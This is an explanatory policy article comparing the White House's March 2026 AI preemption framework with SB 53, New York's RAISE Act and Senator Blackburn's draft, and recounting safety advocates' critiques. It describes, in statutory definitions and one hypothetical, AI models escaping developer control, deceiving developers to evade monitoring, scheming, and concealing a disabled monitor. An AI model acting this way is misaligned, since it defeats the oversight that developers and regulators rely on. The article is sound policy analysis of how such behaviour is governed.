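# How AI safety advocates responded to the White House AI framework of March 2026

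## What did the White House ask Congress to do in March 2026?

On Friday, 20 March 2026, the White House published four pages of recommendations to Congress titled "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". President Donald Trump's administration asked Congress to pass a national AI law that would override many existing and future state AI laws. Within days, people who work on the dangers of advanced AI objected that states would lose the power to set safety rules for AI developers and that the federal government would put almost nothing in its place. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that, for this reason, he could not support even a strong version of the plan.

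Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Both are called preemption. When Congress preempts state law, it can write its own rules on the subject or write none, and much of the dispute over the framework is about which of these the White House proposed. In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on states making or enforcing AI laws, usually for a set number of years.

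A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such a model could do or help someone do, such as building a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack, or escaping its developers' control. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with frontier risk directly. Congress had not passed a similar law.

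### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

The first attempt at preemption began in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who leads the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium at a hearing. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes the original proposal as a ten-year ban on any state regulation of AI, which its backers wanted in Trump's large tax and spending bill. Lawmakers then turned it into a funding condition, so that only states that backed off AI regulation could get certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. In the final days, Cruz offered Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, a compromise of five years with exemptions for some laws, including ones that protect children and musicians. Blackburn pulled out of the deal and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington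 Democrat, in moving to strike the entire proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on 1 July.

Opponents of preemption have cited that number ever since. Jones (2026), in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, uses it as evidence that Congress knows how unpopular preemption is. The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the compromise had collapsed, and he maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. The opposition was real and crossed party lines (a majority of Republican governors had signed a letter against the moratorium), but the 99 senators who voted to remove one text at the end of an all-night session did not necessarily all oppose every form of preemption.

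Both sides made nearly the same arguments in 2026 as they had that summer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told Cruz that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media objected that states would have lost the means to protect people and got "nothing in return at the federal level".

The second attempt went through the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress treats it as a must-pass law. Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, as the leaders of the drive. In November, Trump called for Congress either to attach a federal standard to the defense bill or to pass one separately, according to the law firm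 Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. But the proposal that reached the negotiators would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal regulation, if Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described it correctly. On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the proposal but that Republicans were still looking for another, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

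Nine days later Trump signed an executive order on the same subject, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to use their existing powers to put pressure on the states. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose their eligibility for part of a federal broadband program, as far as the law allows, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

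Two regulators also got instructions. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission had to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state laws. The framework that followed does not include any disclosure standard.

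The framework comes from section 8 of the order, in which Trump told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to recommend a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. He also told them not to propose preempting lawful state measures on child safety, most data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Whether they followed this instruction, especially on child safety, was later disputed. Jones considers the order fairly weak without Congress behind it, and thinks this is why the White House went back to Congress in March.

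### The case for one rulebook

Sacks and Kratsios, the public faces of the framework, had both supported the 2025 moratorium, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Fox News that the country needed one national policy instead of a patchwork of 50, and that he wanted Congress to pass it "this year". He and Sacks had spent the previous weeks meeting lawmakers, including the Republican leaders of both chambers. Six days after the framework's release, Sacks announced that he was leaving his post as AI adviser to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported.

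Their case rests on several claims, most of which Trump had already made in the December order. They argue that fifty sets of rules are harder to comply with than one, especially for start-ups. Trump argued that some states use AI law to push ideology into models. He cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force a model to give false answers. They also argue that some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders, and that all of this slows American companies in a race with China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and that the most restrictive states should not be able to dictate national policy.

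Companies have to comply only with bills that pass, so the 1,000 bills are a poor measure of the burden. According to *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026), four states had laws that set some rules for AI across the private sector: Colorado, California, Utah and Texas. Other states had narrower laws. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) notes, for example, that Nevada and Illinois had extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots.

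The point about restrictive states is stronger. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one large state's rule about training can in effect become the rule for every state. This supports having a single set of rules but doesn't settle how demanding they should be. The administration wants them to be "minimally burdensome", a phrase that appears in both the December order and the framework, and safety advocates dispute this part. Several of them would accept a national standard if it contained real duties for frontier developers.

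### The seven parts

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) is three pages long, excluding the title page, and contains a little over 30 recommendations, by Kraus's count. The table summarizes each part.

| Part | What the White House asked Congress to do |
|---|---|
| I. Children and parents | Require age checks and protections against sexual exploitation and self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use; give parents better controls; avoid vague content standards and open-ended liability |
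| II. Communities | Keep data centers from raising household electricity bills; speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure; fight AI scams; make sure that national security agencies understand frontier models; help small businesses adopt AI |
| III. Creators | Leave the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal; consider collective licensing and a right against AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness |
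| IV. Free speech | Stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to change content for partisan or ideological reasons; give Americans a means of redress |
| V. Innovation | Set up regulatory sandboxes for testing AI applications; open federal datasets to AI developers; create no new federal rulemaking body for AI |
| VI. Workforce | Put AI training into existing education and job programs; study how AI changes work, task by task; support AI programs at land-grant institutions |
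| VII. Preemption | Override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set one national standard, leaving the states three kinds of power |

In several recommendations, the White House asks Congress to leave certain matters alone. Others are firmly worded but lack detail. For example, AI services must "implement features" that reduce the risk of self-harm, but the framework doesn't specify which features. Kraus gives a short list of what the AI industry would find most demanding in the framework: parental controls, protections for children's privacy and mental health, higher electricity costs, and coordination with national security agencies. He concludes that enacting the framework exactly as written would produce a highly industry-friendly law.

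The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the press release of the same day, lists six objectives, which match the first six parts of the framework and do not include preemption. Jones wrote that the White House had left preemption out of the release altogether because it knew how unpopular the provision was. That is slightly overstated. The release never uses the word "preempt", but it says that the framework can succeed only if it applies uniformly across the country, and that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine it. Readers who knew the history would have understood this as a call for preemption.

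### What states would lose and what they would keep

In Part VII, the White House first asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It did not define an undue burden, but it added two broad tests: states should not govern areas "better suited to the Federal Government" or act against the national strategy of global AI dominance. It then named three things that states should not do.

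First, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls inherently interstate, with implications for foreign policy and national security. Kraus takes "development" to mean making models rather than using them, and on that reading parts of SB 53 are a likely target.

The White House also asked that states not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Kraus gives the example of Colorado's AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. Under the act, businesses that use AI to help make hiring or lending decisions must carry out annual impact assessments and run a risk management program. Businesses that make the same decisions without AI must obey anti-discrimination laws but don't have these extra requirements.

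The last prohibition would bar states from penalizing a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model. If a swindler writes fraudulent emails with a chatbot, the state could still punish the swindler, but it could not punish the chatbot's maker for that crime.

Against this stand three kinds of power that the states would keep:

- Their traditional police powers, meaning a state's general authority to protect its residents, to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. A law of general applicability is one that does not single out AI, such as an ordinary fraud statute, though lawyers disagree about the exact limits of the term.
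- Zoning and other authority over where AI infrastructure goes. This matters in practice, since local resistance has already delayed or blocked some data centers.
- Rules for the state's own use of AI, whether it buys the system or uses it in services such as policing and public education.

The framework is a more careful proposal than the original 2025 moratorium. The White House conceded some areas to the states from the start and paired preemption with a list of federal measures. But it asked for more in one respect, because the framework has no end date, while the moratorium would have expired after ten years, or five in the compromise version.

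The framework does not have the force of law. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the recommendations nonbinding, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) told companies that they had no new obligations yet. The framework left every state AI law in force. To change that, Congress would have to pass a bill, which Kim and O'Brien judged difficult in a midterm election year because it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. House Republican leaders still endorsed the framework immediately. Kraus expects the White House to use it as a guide in negotiations and thinks Congress is unlikely to simply enact it, so the advocates were in effect arguing over the White House's opening position.

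### Who the AI safety advocates are

AI safety advocates are writers and groups who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, especially frontier risk. They disagreed about how bad the framework was. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through it line by line and praised parts of it, most of all the part on free speech.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was harsher. Its president, Brad Carson, a former congressman from Oklahoma, called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry" in a statement that MacKenzie published the same day in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Carson founded ARI in late 2023 with the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. The advocacy group campaigns on companion chatbots, scams and privacy as well as AI-powered biological threats and the misalignment of powerful systems.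 Carson's attacks on the framework over harm to children therefore reflect a long-standing concern of the group, and his words are not always evidence of what people focused on frontier risk thought.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, called the framework a "handout to Big Tech" in the statement that Jones published. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Kim and O'Brien that retraining programs would make no impact when companies openly hope to replace human labor.

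Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* was among the first articles to point out that the framework had no policy on frontier risk. Transformer is a news publication from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its main funder, as its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses, is Coefficient Giving, which also supports ARI. It says that its funders have no say in what it covers, and its reporters do not speak for the advocacy groups they write about.

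## What did the framework say about the most capable AI models?

Only one of the framework's thirty or so recommendations, in Part II, mentions frontier models. The White House asked Congress to make sure that the right national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what frontier models can do and what this means for national security. It also wanted the agencies to make plans to deal with any concerns, "including through consultation with frontier AI model developers".

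That recommendation assigns tasks only to the government. Developers would not have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publish the results, report accidents or protect an employee who reports a safety concern. Their only role is to be consulted by agencies, and the White House did not propose requiring them to answer, so an agency might learn only what a developer chose to share about a new model. The document also does not name an agency to do the work or mention any specific danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

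The recommendation still has some value. Officials who can't judge what a model can do will respond badly to it under any law, and Congress could probably fit a testing program under the instruction to make plans. But the White House didn't ask for a testing program, and the only method it mentioned was consultation.

In Part V, the framework also advised Congress against creating "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended that existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with help from industry-led standards. This is reasonable for a model that screens loan applications, because bank regulators already understand lending. But a single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and help with chemistry, and no federal regulator focuses on general-purpose models. Congress could follow the advice and still give an existing department new powers over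 frontier developers, but the White House didn't recommend any.

Transformer's early observation that the framework had no policy on frontier risk is slightly too strong. The White House recognized that frontier models might raise national security concerns, and it wanted the government to prepare for them. But the critics were right that the framework placed no duty on the companies that build the models.

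The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had been more specific. It included federal evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, better security at AI companies, research into controlling AI systems, and a stronger federal response to AI incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. In March 2026 the White House did not ask Congress to put any of this into law, beyond the general request for technical capacity.

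### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

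The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

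Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage these risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it keeps thieves from copying an unreleased model. The company must follow its framework. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

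The Legislature did not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company could comply by writing a fairly weak framework and following it exactly, as long as the framework covered the required topics. The law is therefore a transparency requirement, which gives outsiders something to check a company against but doesn't let California block a model.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, for example when someone steals a model and people get hurt as a result. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer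 must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

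The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't report them.

The Legislature expected that Congress might act, so it let the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A company that follows the federal rule would then not have to report to California as well. SB 53 also preempts city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's lawmakers evidently shared some of the White House's dislike of overlapping rules, but they wrote a statewide rule before overriding local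 ones.

### New York's rewritten law

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that passed the same computing threshold and had also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. She complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendments cleared the second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, a week after the White House published the framework.

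The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53, often word for word. The computing and revenue thresholds are the same, and so are the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) nevertheless points to a few important differences. New York is stricter in several places:

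- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they conclude that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is the same as California's.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years that names their main owners, and must pay for the state office that administers the law. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.
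- That office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write regulations and may add further reporting requirements.

The rewritten New York act requires less in other respects. It has no whistleblower protections like California's, and private citizens can't sue under it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In March 2026, the "patchwork of 50" included only two laws on frontier risk, California's and New York's, and they were nearly the same. A company could write one safety framework for both states and meet New York's shorter deadline everywhere. The administration could reply that New York's new office might add requirements that California lacks, or that more states might pass their own versions. This is a fair concern, but it was about future laws, and a federal copy of SB 53 would have dealt with it.

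### What Senator Blackburn proposed

The Blackburn draft, a stricter federal proposal, came out two days before the framework. It is 291 pages long and covers much more than frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Among other things, it would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, repeal Section 230 (the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post), and declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use. It would also let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private citizens sue AI developers over harm from defective products.

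Title VI of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, covers frontier models. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation program for AI systems that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. This is the same figure as in the two state laws, but without a revenue threshold. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over information that could include the system's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Expert testers would try to break the system's safeguards. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it.

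A developer that did not take part in the program could not release its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million per day. This requirement resembles licensing but is weaker, because the draft sets no standard that a system must meet. A developer could join the program, hand over everything the department wanted, receive an alarming report and still release the model. Stronger rules might come later, since the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

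A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had proposed the same program. Some of the draft's critics found the program alarming, especially an instruction to develop options for government control of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, attacked the instruction and argued that the core of the bill seemed designed to undermine American technological leadership.

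Title VI does not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline of the bill from December 2025, had included federal duties much like those in SB 53. Large developers would have had to manage catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, the bill would have preempted state laws on the same subject. By March, the bill no longer contained that section or its preemption clause. Title VI would not override SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so a developer might have had to obey all three.

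The table sets the four texts side by side.

| | Framework | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Blackburn draft, Title VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Recommendations to Congress | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Discussion draft |
| Developers with duties | None | Those above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Those above 10²⁶ operations |
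| Testing | Agencies should understand frontier models | Developers follow their own published methods | Same as SB 53 | Compulsory federal evaluation program |
| Publication | None | Safety framework, plus a report with each new model | Same as SB 53 | None |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None | None |
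| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | At least $1 million per day |

### Which state laws would the framework override?

The missing duties would matter less if states could keep their own. That depends on a few phrases in Part VII. The result is uncertain because judges would interpret whatever wording Congress enacts, but some of the phrases have a legal history and others are clear enough to understand.

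*Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, traces the phrase "undue burdens" in the main clause to the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. Judges have inferred from Congress's power over trade between the states that a state may not unduly burden that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. To decide whether a state law does so, they weigh its burden on interstate trade against its local benefits.

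The White House took the phrase but applied it to burdens on AI, which are not always burdens on interstate trade, and didn't mention local benefits. Just Security concludes that courts would consider only the burden a state law imposes and ignore the state's reasons for it. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because whether a burden is undue depends on what it is weighed against, so a judge might well consider the benefits anyway. Still, the framework has no instruction to do so, and the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national standard would discourage it.

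If this were the only test, SB 53 would have a decent chance of surviving. Shortly before it took effect, the Institute for Law & AI judged that the state AI laws then in force did not significantly burden developers. SB 53 adds some work, but the California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

The bar on states regulating AI development is a much greater threat to state laws on the most capable models, because the White House did not limit it to heavy or unreasonable rules. Just Security objects that AI's interstate reach and importance to national security are reasons for Congress to regulate it, but don't show that states can't. The Institute for Law & AI is more sympathetic and would ideally want the federal government to be the main regulator of frontier development, but it argues that Congress should override state law only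 to the extent that a federal policy replaces it.

Its historical examples help show what was unusual about the framework. In 1978, Congress deregulated the airlines and also stopped states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". That law is a precedent for preempting state rules while cutting federal ones, but it left many other state aviation rules in place, such as those on damaged luggage and pilot licenses. Congress preempted state requirements for medical devices far more broadly, but as part of a very detailed system of federal regulation. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development at all, with almost no federal rules for developers.

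The point where development ends is also unclear. Just Security gives two difficult cases: a law that requires bias audits of training data before a model's release, and a law that requires developers to report their safety tests but doesn't require them to run any. Both apply to developers, but the second doesn't tell them how to build anything. AI agents that adjust themselves while in use would make it even harder to say where development ends.

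The clause on third parties' unlawful conduct would also break with existing law. States have long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, as Just Security points out, and this clause would end that for AI. How far it reaches depends on the word "penalize". That plainly covers fines, but it is unclear whether it covers victims' lawsuits for compensation.

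The framework makes an exception to these clauses for laws of general applicability. The Institute for Law & AI found little useful case law on the term's limits in AI preemption, but it concludes that a court would probably not count SB 53 as generally applicable, because SB 53 places new requirements specifically on AI companies. Its analysis dates from December 2025, before the framework was released, but the White House used the same term and did not define it.

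Many other cases are doubtful. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans using any technology to copy a singer's voice. It doesn't single out AI, but AI is widely understood to be the reason for it. Some states require employers to check automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. The ban on discrimination is general, but the duty to audit applies only to automated tools. Just Security notes that the White House gave no guidance on which of these counts.

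Just Security also warns that general laws may be weak even where they survive. It accuses the AI industry of telling lawmakers that existing law is enough and then telling judges that it doesn't apply. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care to users who treat it as a therapist. If courts accept these arguments, a state would need a law written for AI, which is the kind of law the framework puts at risk.

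### One developer under two state laws

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model for its own research. Outside of any test, the model switches off part of the company's monitoring and conceals this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, the company has 15 days to report the incident to California. Now suppose Congress has enacted the framework's preemption clauses as written, and the company refuses to report.

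California would first look for an exception in the framework. The reporting duty applies only to developers of frontier models, so it is not a generally applicable law. It also has nothing to do with zoning or the state's own use of AI. The state might argue that reporting protects consumers, which the framework allows, but the White House listed consumer protection as an example of generally applicable law, which this duty is not.

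California's best response to the bar on regulating development is that the state regulates only disclosure. The company may build its model however it likes, as long as it tells the state when something goes wrong. The company would answer that the incident happened inside its own laboratory, with an unreleased model, and that the duty to report exists only because it trained a frontier model. The company has the better argument here. California would have a stronger case if the incident involved a model already on the market, though even then the company could say that security risks of this kind are "better suited to the Federal Government".

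The other clauses would help the company less. It would struggle to show that a short report is an undue burden, and the clause on third parties would not apply because no third party did anything unlawful. But the company needs to win on only one clause, and the bar on states regulating AI development is probably enough. Just Security also puts reporting requirements for frontier developers first on its list of laws that would be preempted. If the company won, SB 53 would no longer require it to tell California about the incident, and the framework contains no requirement to tell the federal government.

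An ordinary fraud claim against the same company, by contrast, would almost certainly survive. Suppose the company sold its model to hospitals by lying that an independent laboratory had tested it for safety, and California sued under a fraud statute that applies to every seller and doesn't mention AI. The exception for general laws names fraud. The clause on third parties wouldn't protect the company because the lie was its own, and the bar on development wouldn't apply because the state would be punishing what the company told its customers, not how it built the model.

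Fraud law would be a poor substitute for the report, though, because a fraud case usually needs a false statement that someone relied on, and a company that publishes nothing about its safety testing has made no such statement. SB 53 requires large developers to make these statements and penalizes them if the statements are false or misleading. Without SB 53, the state could still punish a lie about safety, but it could not require a company to disclose anything about its testing.

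The framework is hardest to apply when a criminal uses the model to defraud pensioners and the state sues the developer under ordinary negligence law for leaving out obvious safeguards. The state would rely on the exception for generally applicable laws, which include negligence law. The developer would say that the state is penalizing it for someone else's crime, which the framework forbids. The text supports both readings, and the White House did not say which clause takes precedence.

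## Why did Zvi Mowshowitz call it an improvement but the offer almost nothing?

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the framework on the day it came out and commented on nearly every recommendation. The full title of his review ends with "An Improvement, But My Offer Is (Still Almost) Nothing".

Mowshowitz had careers in the card game Magic, professional gambling and equities trading before he wrote about AI, according to *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems. He later wrote about covid, and his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, now follows AI week by week. The description of another interview, on the podcast directory fyyd, says he spends as much time as anyone in the world tracking AI's progress. He thinks advanced AI might kill everyone, but he doesn't favor regulation in general. In *AI #161 Part 2*, published about a week after the review, he opposed both an immediate pause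 in AI development and a ban on new data centers.

The phrase in the title probably comes from *The Godfather Part II*, although Mowshowitz doesn't name the film. In the film, a US senator insults the mafia boss Michael Corleone and demands a payoff for a casino license, and Corleone replies that his offer is nothing. No Film School's *The Coldest Offer Michael Corleone Ever Makes* contrasts the line with his father's promise to make "an offer he can't refuse".

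Mowshowitz had used similar wording about preemption in *AI #143*, from November 2025. He wrote that AI companies wanted preemption and that, unless someone forced them to offer more, their offer of a federal framework was "nothing, or damn close to nothing". He challenged them to prove him wrong by making actual proposals. The March title, with its "still" and "almost", seems to be his response to the proposal that followed. A week later he also applied the line to the OpenAI Foundation's spending plans, so the argument behind it deserves more attention than the wording.

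### What he wanted before the framework

In July 2025, in *AI #123*, Mowshowitz called the original moratorium "insane" and wrote that it had come dangerously close to passing. By November he said he might accept a moratorium of perhaps two or three years if it came with strong transparency rules and the government was willing to act on what they revealed. He could not see himself accepting ten years. He might tolerate a short moratorium because the president would mostly be the one handling an emergency in that period anyway.

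In November he worried mainly about leverage. Once Congress barred the states from acting, the companies would have what they wanted, and power over AI policy would move to Washington, mostly to the executive branch. Officials could then ignore the new federal rules, or enforce them only against companies they disliked, which he found far scarier at the federal level than in a state. He therefore wanted federal rules that would work without further legislation, even under officials reluctant to enforce them, and that would be safe under a president of either party. Those are demanding requirements for any statute, and he did not offer a draft that would meet them.

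He also argued that Congress could wait to preempt state laws. If states passed a harmful patchwork, Congress could preempt them then and address the specific problems. But with very advanced AI, he wrote, people may not get the chance to see what goes wrong and then react.

This assumes that Congress can preempt quickly when it needs to, but two failed attempts in 2025 suggest otherwise. The Senate had already rejected the first when he wrote this, and the second failed within weeks. He could answer that both failed because nobody could point to a state law doing serious damage. In March he quoted Brad Carson of ARI, who said AI bills make up about 1% of the roughly 125,000 bills that state legislators introduce each year.

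### What he praised

Mowshowitz gave the White House credit, "perhaps most importantly", for going to Congress. In November, after reading a leaked draft of the December order, he had ridiculed its attempt to preempt state laws without passing a law. The framework, he wrote, accepted that the country makes policy through legislation, and that the government needs a policy of its own if it wants to stop others from making theirs. But the December order, with its task force for suing states, remained in place.

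He also saw a political concession in the White House adding so much other material, which acknowledged that it could not attach a ban on state AI laws to a few child-safety rules and expect that to pass. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a Georgetown University research center, suggests that the administration may have put child safety forward to soften the preemption. Both may be true. But the concession looks small given Mowshowitz's view that most of the added material would do little. He described the workforce part as mostly useless and thought the only additions that mattered were the help for infrastructure and the protections for children, chiefly age checks.

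The free speech section surprised Mowshowitz most, and he called it "excellent". In it, the White House asked Congress to protect AI providers from federal pressure to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons.

Mowshowitz wrote that the executive branch was already doing exactly what the White House told Congress to prevent in this part of the framework. By his account, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, was trying to declare Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk because the company would not grant it "unfettered access".

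A law that copied the White House's sentence might have done little for Anthropic in that dispute, though. The department could argue that its reason was military rather than partisan, and that access to a model is separate from the content of its answers. Mowshowitz was right to welcome the principle, but Congress would have to write it more broadly to cover the case that worried him.

The same dispute shaped his view of the recommendation on frontier models. The department's statements had convinced him that it had "no idea how any of this works", so he welcomed the plan to give national security agencies more technical capacity. But he did not expect them to use it for a serious effort on the most important risks, because he thought the administration's actions so far had made the situation worse. This is a judgment about the people in office, so it can't be checked against the framework's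 text.

### The argument that nobody would regulate frontier risk

Mowshowitz made his main objection in pieces, in comments on several parts of the framework. Put together, it goes like this:

1. States may not regulate AI development.
2. The framework does not regulate AI development at the federal level either.
3. Congress should not create a new rulemaking body for AI, and should rely on existing regulators, each in its own field.
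4. Regulation by sector cannot deal with existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, or with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
5. So nobody in government would make rules for the greatest dangers.

The first three steps follow the text closely. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Mowshowitz asserts in a single sentence but which is easy to defend. A sector regulator's authority usually depends on how someone uses a product. If an unreleased model escapes from its developer's computers, nobody has yet used it in medicine or banking. By the time it affects a hospital or a bank, it is too late for that sector's regulator to influence how the developer tested and contained it.

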